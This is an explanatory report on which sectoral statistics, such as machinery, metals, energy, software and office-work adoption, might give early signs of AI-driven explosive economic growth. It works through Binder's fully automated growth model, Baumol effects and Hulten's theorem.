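# Early sectoral indicators of transformative economic growth driven by AI

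## What is transformative growth, and what would an early sectoral sign of it be?

Transformative growth is a rise in economic growth at least as important as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The idea goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, he defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, in far less time. Economists have since taken up the idea. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* follows statistics, mostly from the US, in which such a change should appear. The lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 warning that AI could bring a transformation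 larger than the Industrial Revolution.

An early sectoral sign would be a change in the data for particular industries, such as chips, electricity or software, that appears before any clear change in the data for the whole economy. There is no agreed list of such signs. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) treats the early detection of an AI-driven growth explosion as an open research question.

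### Thresholds and doubling times

Researchers set very different thresholds for transformative growth. Explosive growth, the extreme case, usually means that gross world product (the total output of all countries) grows by 30 percent a year or more, the threshold Tom Davidson used in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had set the threshold for transformative AI at 20 to 30 percent, roughly ten times the current pace. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth more carefully, requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year. Without the comparison to the earlier peak, recovery from a war that halved world output would count as explosive growth.

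Brynjolfsson and his co-authors set a much lower bar. They require total factor productivity (explained below) to grow at no less than three to five times its historical average rate. If that average were 1 percent a year, a round number for illustration, a country could clear the bar with output growing by perhaps 5 or 6 percent a year. Such a country would be doing extraordinarily well, but its growth would still be far below 30 percent.

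US economic growth has been slow and remarkably steady, at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) clarifies that this figure is for income per person, so total output grew somewhat faster as the population rose. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived during that period. Jones finds no sign that any of them changed the long-run growth rate, so AI would be unusual if it did.

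Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years with the view that world growth could pass 30 percent a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three cases for the United States up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15 percent a year, half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, but the model leaves out robotics and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development.

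Compound growth makes these rates differ more than they seem to.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to double | Size after 25 years, if 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | US income per person since 1870 | 35 | 1.6 |
| 15 percent | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues for 2030 | 5.0 | 33 |
| 20 percent | Lower end of Cotra's range | 3.8 | 95 |
| 30 percent | Usual threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 | 706 |

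### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total of what a country produces in a year or a quarter, with each good or service weighted by its value. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, describes gross world product in the same way. To avoid counting anything twice, statisticians do not separately count intermediate inputs, which are the goods and services that a business uses up in making something else. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell gave an example, with invented numbers, in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. A café sells a cup of coffee for five dollars. One dollar goes to the staff, one to the owners, and three to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. The café has added two dollars of value, and the suppliers' three dollars are already included in the price of the coffee. An AI subscription that a law firm buys is also an intermediate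 input, so it enters GDP only through the legal services that the firm sells.

Nominal output is measured at the prices people actually paid. Real output is adjusted to remove price changes, and the growth thresholds refer to real output. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, put nominal growth at 6.2 percent and real growth at 4.3 percent. Rising prices account for the difference. Both figures are annual rates. Real output rose by about 1 percent over the three months, and four quarters of growth at that pace would add up to 4.3 percent.

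Statisticians convert nominal output to real output by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator. Suppose spending on servers rises from $100 billion to $120 billion while the price index for servers falls by 10 percent. Real output is then 120 divided by 0.9, or about $133 billion at the original prices, so the sector has grown by a third although its sales grew by a fifth. The gap between the two growth rates comes from the fall in the price index. For computers, which can do far more each year, most of the measured fall in price can come from statisticians' adjustment for quality.

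Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same workers with the same equipment turn out more. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the second cause. Economists start from the growth of output and subtract what they can put down to more capital and more labour, weighting each by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labour share × growth of hours)

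The capital share is the part of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, and the labour share is the part that goes to workers. Korinek and colleagues put the US labour share at 60 percent today, which leaves 40 percent for capital. If output grows by 4 percent in a year, capital by 5 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, labour productivity rises by about 3 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises by 4 − 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4 percent, and the other 1.6 points of labour productivity growth come from the extra capital behind each hour of work. TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it absorbs any error in measuring output, capital or hours.

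The capital share also matters in its own right. If machines could do all work, almost all income would go to the people who own them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy moves in this direction by 2030, with the labour share falling from 60 percent to 45 percent.

### Why look at sectors

A sector's contribution to growth is its share of the economy multiplied by its real growth rate. This is because real GDP growth is the average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of GDP, as Trammell explained to Epoch AI.

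Suppose a sector makes up 2 percent of the economy, which is about the size of software in the United States according to Conversable Economist. If its real output grows by 50 percent in a year, it adds 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point, to total growth. If the other 98 percent of the economy grows at 2 percent, it adds 1.96 points, so the whole economy grows by 2.96 percent instead of the 2 percent it would have reached had the sector grown at the same rate as the rest.

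A sector that makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and grows by 50 percent in a year adds a twentieth of a percentage point to overall growth, too little to notice. If it keeps up that pace while the rest of the economy grows at 2 percent and relative prices stay constant, its contribution is still under a quarter of a point after four years. It takes eight years for the contribution to reach a full point, by which time the sector's output has risen about 26-fold and its share of the economy has passed 2 percent.

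Estimates of total growth are themselves uncertain. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put real growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3 percent the next month, a revision of 0.9 percentage points. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 0.1 percent at the start of 2025, 4 percent in the next quarter and 0.2 percent by the end of that year. Annual figures are steadier, so comparing a sector's effect with quarterly figures is a little unfair. Even so, a sector could grow explosively for most of a decade and change total growth by no more than this one revision, although the sector's own figures would show the change from the first year.

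This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that relative prices stay constant. The products of fast-growing industries usually become cheaper, and if buyers can't easily substitute them for other things, the sector's share of spending may stop rising or even shrink. A boom in one industry is therefore a reason to look more closely at the rest of the economy, but it doesn't prove that other industries will boom too.

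### Leading, coincident and lagging signs

Economists who study ordinary booms and recessions sort statistics by when they move. Leading indicators move before output does. They include new equipment orders, investment plans and asset prices, which all depend on what people expect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list share prices, energy prices and interest rates among the possible early signals of transformative AI. Such indicators can mislead, since share prices, for example, reflect investors' hopes even when those hopes turn out to be wrong.

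Coincident signs move with the economy. The main ones for this subject are output and productivity. The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates US recessions follows a handful of monthly series, including employment, industrial production, personal income without government transfers, and manufacturing and trade sales. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) plots them together.

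Some signs appear only after growth has changed. Wage shares lag because pay adjusts slowly when output jumps. Benchmark revisions also come late, when statisticians use fuller records to correct several years of estimates. Econbrowser notes that the 2026 revision of US industrial production left both industrial and manufacturing output about 1.4 points lower, relative to January 2025, than earlier figures had shown. Anyone who had read the earlier figures as the start of an industrial acceleration would have had to partly retract that conclusion.

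The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks direct measures of economic impact and avoids leading indicators, which it regards as more speculative. This protects it from hype but means it detects changes later. Trammell told Epoch AI that tests of this sort are like a weather forecaster looking out of the window to say whether it is raining. He made an exception for chip production. If it came to need no human labour anywhere in its supply chain, he argued, that would be closer to a real forecast, because abundant chips could then drive the automation of everything else.

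As his exception shows, the output of chip factories is a coincident measure for the chip industry and may be a leading one for the economy as a whole. It leads only if growth spreads from chips to other industries.

### An investment boom or growth from use

AI can raise GDP through investment or through use. In an investment boom, firms buy chips, build data centres and connect them to the grid. GDP includes that construction and equipment even if nobody ever does anything valuable with it. This growth appears in AI-producing sectors, the industries that supply chips, servers, data centres, power and models. Growth from use comes when a bank, a hospital or a shop produces more with the workers and capital it already has. It should appear as higher productivity in AI-using sectors, which buy AI to make something else.

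Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose spending on data centres, all of it on domestic products, goes from 1 percent of GDP to 2 percent in a single year. That adds about one point to growth. If spending then stays at the new level, it adds nothing further, and if it falls back, it subtracts about a point. Imports weaken the effect even during the rise. When an American firm buys a server from abroad, investment and imports rise by the same amount, and because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, the purchase leaves GDP unchanged.

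Much of US growth in late 2026 comes from the AI investment boom. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, credited AI investment and consumer spending, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes the pick-up from the second quarter mainly to faster investment and a recovery in government spending. Neither explanation shows how much the buyers of AI benefit from using it. Labour productivity doesn't show this either, because extra equipment raises it even without a gain in efficiency. TFP in the sectors that use AI would be a better test if it could be measured well.

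The build-up to a take-off and the take-off itself can move the same statistic in opposite directions. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a rising ratio of capital to output as a sign that a take-off is approaching. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left it out of its tracker. Some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation goes far enough to raise output much, which would raise the ratio. In a real take-off, though, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, which would lower it.

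The boom still matters, because firms invest when they expect use to follow, usually after a delay. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades after they arrived, once businesses had reorganised around them. So a lack of visible gains in AI-using sectors is weak evidence that gains will never come. Korinek and colleagues similarly conclude that AI's muted effects on the US labour market so far are consistent with both modest change and the very beginning of extreme change. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios comes after 2027.

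## Which sectors would speed up first?

Researchers answer this question differently, largely because they have different stages of AI in mind. While companies are still buying and installing AI, the industries that supply it should grow first, because companies need servers before they can run models. Once companies put AI to use, the gains should come in software and offices, where it can already do much of the work. Some AI researchers expect research, especially on AI itself, to accelerate before the wider economy changes much. If AI and robots later replace most human labour, growth should be fastest in machinery, metals and construction, because those industries make the equipment that every industry needs to expand.

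### The suppliers of AI

The main reason to expect AI-producing sectors to speed up first is that chipmakers, server makers and data centre builders do their work before anyone uses the result. Their growth should therefore come before any gains among their customers.

Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, used an agent-based model to study what happens when such suppliers become more productive. The model simulates many firms and households adjusting their prices, orders and output step by step. It covers 163 industries in 49 countries and regions and starts from the 2022 world economy. They raised total factor productivity (TFP) only in digital industries, such as computing, telecommunications and electronics. Those industries expanded, became more important suppliers to the rest of the economy and drew in workers, many of them from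 services in several countries. Gross output, which includes intermediate inputs, rose more than GDP, and value added fell in some industries. Sales figures for AI suppliers could therefore exaggerate how much a boom adds to the economy.

The simulation can't show which sector would speed up first, because Dueñas and Mandel chose digital industries as the source of the productivity gain. They also fixed each country's total labour and capital. The argument from timing is more persuasive, but growth among suppliers still isn't a strong sign of transformation, because equipment orders also come first in ordinary technology booms and in bubbles.

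### Research

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI will automate mental work before physical work. Documents and screen recordings provide plenty of training data for mental tasks, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Once developers have trained a capable model, they can run millions of copies of it, but millions of robots would take years to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI research to be among the first fields automated because it covers a fairly narrow range of tasks and takes place entirely on computers.

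The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less. They guess a doubling time of one to four years for robots, which is one of the weaker numbers in what they describe as a rough research note.

In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the speedup starts with AI improving its own algorithms. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, has AI research speeding up first, then other sciences and robotics, and industry last. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect hard-to-automate tasks to slow this process. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

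Even if research speeds up first, sector data may not show it. Companies seldom sell their own research, so most of it has no market price, and statisticians value it largely at cost. If a laboratory spent the same amount and made ten times as many discoveries, its measured research output would hardly change. The gain would appear in the data later, through better or cheaper products, and only if price indices captured the improvement.

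### Heavy industry in a fully automated economy

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays, makes the most detailed case that heavy industry would speed up first. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and technology otherwise stayed the same.

He starts from the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. One entry, for example, gives the value of the steel in each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder's shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment and how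 quickly they wear out.

With these tables Binder can work out where all output goes:

output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption + exports

He then sets consumption and exports to zero, so that everything left over becomes new capital. The result is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate an economy can sustain if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

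Suppose an economy produces only one good. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment to produce. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, enough to expand capacity at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63 a year. Because the new equipment immediately starts producing more equipment, growth compounds continuously, and output doubles in about 13 months.

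In the full model, Binder solves the same problem for 398 US sectors at once:

(I − A − D) x = g B x

Here x lists each sector's output, A the inputs used up per dollar of output, D the capital that wears out, and B the capital that production requires. I is the identity matrix, and g is the growth rate. Steel mills, machine shops and power plants have to expand together because each needs the others' products. Only one mix of industries lets every sector grow at the maximum rate, and Binder calculates both the mix and the rate.

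Binder assumes that every industry replaces the workers it loses with capital, buying computing for all of them and robot bodies for those who did physical work. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, or about $260,000 a year. It therefore produces as much value as it cost in about six weeks, which is its payback time. He gives a server a payback time of about a week, although the figures in his appendix, $425,000 of data-centre capital for every 130 workers paid $70,000 a year, imply about two and a half weeks. The argument doesn't depend on the difference. Factories, mines and power plants take much longer to reproduce themselves, and they determine the rate of growth.

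If labour were free and factories ran as they do today, the Von Neumann growth rate would be 0.61 a year, and output would double in 1.1 years. Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the rate only to 0.56. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing labour took ten times as much computing, the rate would be 0.33 and output would double in 2.1 years. Running plants around the clock, as in wartime, raises the central estimate from 0.56 to 0.79. Binder then allows for costlier mining and energy and for the time needed to install equipment and construct buildings, which lowers the estimate to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years.

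People would also consume some of the output. With a standard economic model of saving, Binder gets a rate of 0.32, or growth of about 38 percent a year. That is above the usual threshold for explosive growth, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because he expects prices to change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

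On the fastest growth path, the economy would look very different:

| Sector | Multiple of today's share | Share of US output today | Share on the growth path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 5.8 | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction | 4.1 | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
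| Robot manufacturing | – | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | – | 0.5% |

The six established industries in the table produce about a tenth of US output today and would produce more than three fifths of it on the growth path. Machinery changes most, and its output would grow 32-fold if the economy reached this mix by the time total output doubled. Robot makers and data centres together would account for less than 2 percent of output, although electronics, which includes chips, would grow a great deal. Binder warns against taking the shares literally because they use today's prices, and puts more weight on the multiples.

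### How the economy would get there

The growth path describes an economy that has already changed its mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change from today's US economy. He uses 71 broader sectors because the calculation is too slow with 398. He imagines a planner who decides at each moment how much each sector should produce and invest, while consumption and net exports stay at today's levels.

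The planner's final goal has little effect on which industries should grow first. By the turnpike theorem, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in the distant future should first build up the industries that grow fastest together, then switch to shoes near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip usually does best to take the motorway, even if it isn't the most direct route.

In all of Binder's scenarios, machinery and primary metals double within months. Construction takes somewhat longer. Of the sectors that matter most for growth, the slowest is utilities, which supply electricity and other energy. The table shows how many years utilities need to double, not counting any construction lags.

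| Scenario | Output ×2 | Output ×4 | Output ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as today | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, plants run as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, plants run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals start far below the level rapid growth requires, so a modest shift of resources can double them. Energy production is already a large part of the economy, and adding to it takes a lot of capital. Once utilities have doubled, though, the economy has largely reached its new mix of sectors, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long.

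New factories and power plants also take time to build. Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for an economy with robot construction crews working day and night. This delay would lengthen the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to about 4.

### What a statistician would look for

Faster growth should appear in the statistics for machinery and metals first, then construction, then energy. In Binder's model, fast growth in machinery and metals precedes any doubling of energy output, probably by two years or more. That gap could be useful because Binder regards energy production as the best single measure of the size of a fast-growing economy.

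Energy figures would show unusually fast growth well before output doubled, because doubling in 2.4 to 4.3 years requires average growth of roughly 17 to 33 percent a year.

Spending would also shift toward investment. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, according to Binder's shorter essay, and much of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. If consumption didn't grow at all, his planner would be saving more than 60 percent of output by the second year and close to 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doesn't expect any real economy to hold consumption down for that long, so the shift would be smaller, but investment should still take a rapidly growing share of output.

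Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the short run, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. This could mislead anyone who expects automation to make everything cheaper from the start. He also expects idle factories to start up again, and factory employment might even grow while the boom lasted.

Construction figures should be broken down by building type, because factory construction could soar while office construction collapsed, and the industry total would understate both changes. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that companies can change their production methods to suit cheap machine labour, and output then doubles every four to eight months. Much of the saving comes from offices, which companies without human staff don't need.

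The input-output tables behind the model would give little early warning. The Census Bureau runs the underlying survey every five years, the tables take years to compile, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. The Federal Reserve's monthly figures on industrial production and the use of factory capacity are available much sooner.

Even timely figures could mislead, since rearmament or a burst of data-centre construction would also raise demand for machinery and metals. It would help to know who was buying the machines. Sales mostly to data centres would be consistent with an ordinary AI investment boom, but if a growing share went to makers of machine tools, robots and factory equipment, industry would be closer to reproducing itself. Another test is whether labour is disappearing from the whole supply chain. That would raise the network-adjusted capital share, which is the fraction of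 spending on a good that ultimately goes to owners of capital.

### How far the model can be trusted

Binder's order of sectors depends most on full automation. In August 2026 he wrote that AI systems were not close to doing all the mental work that people do, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. He presents the model as an account of what would follow from full automation. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum added that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, and Binder would probably accept much of it, since he calls full automation a question about technology rather than economics.

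He doesn't think a few tasks that can't be automated would limit growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so a shortage of electricians could delay new factories even if many accountants were looking for work.

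Assuming a planner with perfect foresight is also generous, because such a planner puts resources into machine tools from the first day, while private investors would need to believe in the boom before investing. Binder acknowledges that they might be slow to start. He also points out an error in the other direction, because the economy may already have moved towards automation and heavy industry by the time full automation arrives.

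High saving matters less than it might seem. Utilities double in 4.3 years if society saves 50 percent of output and construction takes half a year, and in 6.7 years if society saves 30 percent and construction takes a year. Lower saving should also reduce the early surge in machinery, but there is no obvious reason it would reverse the order in which sectors speed up.

Trade could matter more for anyone who watches only American statistics. Binder's growth-rate calculation leaves out trade, and his transition model holds net exports constant, so the United States must make the extra machinery it needs to expand. But American companies could order machine tools from Germany, Japan or China. The early surge might then show up in those countries' factory output and in US imports, with little change in US machinery production. Binder's calculations for 18 rich countries, based on coarser tables,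 suggest that many could grow at broadly similar maximum rates, so he has no special reason to expect a boom to begin in the United States.

In a simpler version of the transition model, investors put just 0.1 percent of GDP each year into fully automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. Binder calculates that total output would still double in about twelve years. An automated sector that doubles every year or so would make up only a few percent of output after six years, so its growth would be hard to spot without separate figures for automated factories.

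### Signs under partial automation

AI could change physical industries before robots replace many people. Davidson and Hadshar expect a stage in which AI directs human workers, perhaps using cameras and microphones to give each person real-time advice. They very roughly guess that physical output could rise about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. If they are even partly right, output per hour and employment should both rise in construction and manufacturing.

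The number of robots is another indicator to watch. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and they tentatively estimate that self-reproducing robots could double in about a year with current physical technology. If the doubling time fell from six years to three, that would be an early sign that self-reproduction was under way, although falling robot prices could have the same effect.

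Software and office work could speed up sooner than either, because companies can use AI there without waiting for better robots. Economists usually identify the jobs most open to change by their exposure, an estimate of how much of a job AI could help with. For the standard measure, published in 2023, Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if a general AI system could do this directly, 0.5 if the system would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise.

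An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time spent on each. If a worker spends 40 percent of the day on tasks that score 1, 40 percent on tasks that score 0.5 and the rest on tasks that score 0, the occupation scores 0.6.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, updated this measure using seven newer AI models, recent news and research, and data on how people use the AI model Claude. Legal occupations score 0.60 in the new index, and business and financial ones 0.55. Both are higher than in the 2023 measure, while the other 20 occupational groups score lower. The score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86, and the score for court reporters, who have to work in real time, falls from 0.96 to 0.21. Occupations that score above 0.5 employ 30 million US workers, or 23 percent.

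That total depends heavily on how much weight to give tasks that need extra software or vision, which no data can settle. The number of highly exposed workers falls to 8.6 million if these tasks get no weight and rises to 45 million if they get full weight. With the 2023 scores, the range is 5.5 million to 74 million. The general finding that office work is exposed is more reliable than any count of exposed workers.

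Exposure also implies less growth than the scores might suggest. If exposed tasks fill 60 percent of a job and AI halves the time they take, the same work needs 70 percent of the hours, and output per hour rises by 43 percent. Spread over five years, that is a little over 7 percent a year, after which the gain stops unless AI improves or spreads to more tasks. Even if the exposed tasks took no time at all, output per hour would reach only 2.5 times its original level. These would be very good results for a law firm or a bank, but on their own they wouldn't produce decades of explosive growth.

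Each sector employs people in many occupations. A car factory employs accountants, and a bank employs security guards, so AI's effect on a sector depends on its mix of jobs. The effect also depends on demand. A bank that needs fewer hours to handle the same number of loans has become more productive, but its output grows only if customers want more loans or better service.

Use of AI is much lower than exposure suggests. Mouchel and colleagues found measurable use of Claude for only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match. This is a lower bound, because people may use other AI products for the rest. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) adds that a record of use doesn't show whether anyone has come to rely on AI for their work. Even so, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that European workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use generative AI, although the estimated effect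 fell by about half after accounting for workers' skills, organisations and industries.

US business surveys show a similar pattern. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau's sector figures include 39.7 percent in information, which includes software publishing, and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, according to Your AI Reference's *Census data shows AI adoption gap between large and small U.S. firms* (2026). Professional services and education are also among the leaders, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Agriculture, transportation and construction are well behind, and manufacturing is in the lower half.

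The surveys count any business that uses AI, so a firm that occasionally drafts emails with it counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around it. The measured rate also depends on the wording of the question. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in the production of goods and services and began asking about its use in any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports a measured rate of 10 percent that September and 17.3 percent after the change. If the two series were joined, most of the apparent surge in adoption would come from the change of definition.

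Surveys of workers show higher rates of AI use than surveys of firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, when the Census Bureau counted about 18 percent of firms as having adopted AI. Some of the gap probably arises because a large employer counts as one firm but employs many people, and some because workers use AI without a formal decision by their employer.

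Businesses' plans may give a little advance notice. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June was in line with those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). This is only one successful forecast, but a sharp rise in planned use in a single sector would be worth following up in that sector's productivity figures.

The sectors that lead in AI use differ greatly from those that lead in Binder's model. Construction is among the slowest adopters, yet its share of output quadruples on his growth path, while office work largely drops out of production. Both patterns could hold at successive stages, with office work speeding up under partial automation and heavy industry taking the lead once machines can also do physical work. Some of the early leaders would then fall behind. A fall in spending on offices and administrative services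 during a surge in machinery output could therefore mean that automation was advancing, though on its own the fall would look like the start of a recession.

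## Why can one sector grow explosively while the whole economy does not?

A fast-growing sector adds less and less to total growth if its products become so cheap that its share of spending shrinks. The slower sectors then determine how fast the whole economy grows.

Whether the sector's share of spending shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one good or input with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent fall in a product's relative price raises its relative quantity by about 0.5 percent, so the sector's share falls. At an elasticity of 2, the quantity rises by about 2 percent and the share grows. At an elasticity of 1, the lower price and higher quantity cancel out, so the share stays the same.

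### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol developed the best-known form of this argument in the 1960s. Employers in different industries compete for the same workers, so when factories become more productive and pay more, barbershops have to raise wages too or lose barbers to them. A barber still gives about the same number of haircuts an hour, so haircuts become more expensive. Industries that improve slowly therefore tend to take a growing share of spending, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease.

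Suppose a village has 100 hours of labour, an hour produces either one television or one haircut, and people always want equal numbers of both. They spend 50 hours on each. If television makers then become ten times as productive, the village can spend about 9 hours on televisions and 91 on haircuts, producing about 91 of each. Output has risen by 82 percent, but televisions now account for 9 percent of spending instead of half. Another tenfold improvement in televisions would raise output by only 9 percent, and a third such improvement would raise it by less than 1 percent.

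The same shift has slowed American growth. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimated that the growing weight of sectors where productivity rises slowly took 20 percentage points off US total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year.

If the elasticity is above 1, buyers instead shift their spending towards the fast sector, and total consumption growth approaches that sector's growth rate. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, called this "Baumol's cost euphoria". Even then, consumption can't grow faster than the fastest sector. Nordhaus concluded that growth without an upper limit would require firms to be able to replace labour and other ordinary inputs easily with information technology.

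### A worked example

Economists often describe substitution with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)Z^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is total output, X is the output of the fast sector, and Z is the output of everything else. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). If a is 0.1 and X and Z both start at 1, the fast sector begins with 10 percent of spending. Suppose X then grows 100-fold while Z stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and total output is 1 ÷ (0.1/100 + 0.9), or about 1.11.

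| Elasticity | Rise in total output | Fall in the relative price of X | X's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 10,000-fold | 0.1% |
| 1 | 58% | 100-fold | 10% |
| 2 | 261% | 10-fold | 53% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, further growth in X would add almost nothing to total output, because even an infinite amount of X would leave output only 11.1 percent above where it started.

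The differences take time to appear in total growth. Suppose X grows by 50 percent a year. In the first year, total output grows by 3.4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, 4.1 percent at 1 and 4.5 percent at 2. GDP revisions can easily exceed those gaps. By the tenth year, growth is 0.1 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, still 4.1 percent at 1 and 19 percent at 2. The differences appear much sooner in X's share of spending. After one year, that share has fallen from 10 percent to 6.9 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and risen to 12 percent at 2.

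### Hulten's theorem

For small changes, the elasticity hardly matters. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales equal to 5 percent of GDP gets 1 percent more output from the same inputs, total output rises by about 0.05 percent. The theorem includes sales to other businesses because cheaper steel also makes cars cheaper, so the shares of all industries add up to more than 100 percent.

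The theorem holds only for small changes because a large change alters the shares. In the worked example, a 1 percent rise in X raises total output by about 0.1 percent at all three elasticities. If X grew 100-fold and its share stayed at 10 percent, output would rise by 58 percent, but the share stays constant only if the elasticity is 1.

A low elasticity also makes losses larger than gains. At 0.5, doubling X raises total output by 5.3 percent, while halving it lowers output by 9.1 percent. This may help explain why oil shocks do so much damage. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) notes that rapid rises in the oil price preceded almost all US recessions and seemed to matter more than the oil sector's size would suggest. When Baqaee and Farhi accounted for such nonlinear effects, the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world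 output almost tripled. In an AI boom, an electricity shortage could similarly hold back growth by more than the sector's modest share of GDP would suggest.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to the tasks within production. A product usually needs many steps, and doing one extremely well can't make up for doing another badly. Jones calls the steps that hold back the rest "weak links." The idea draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

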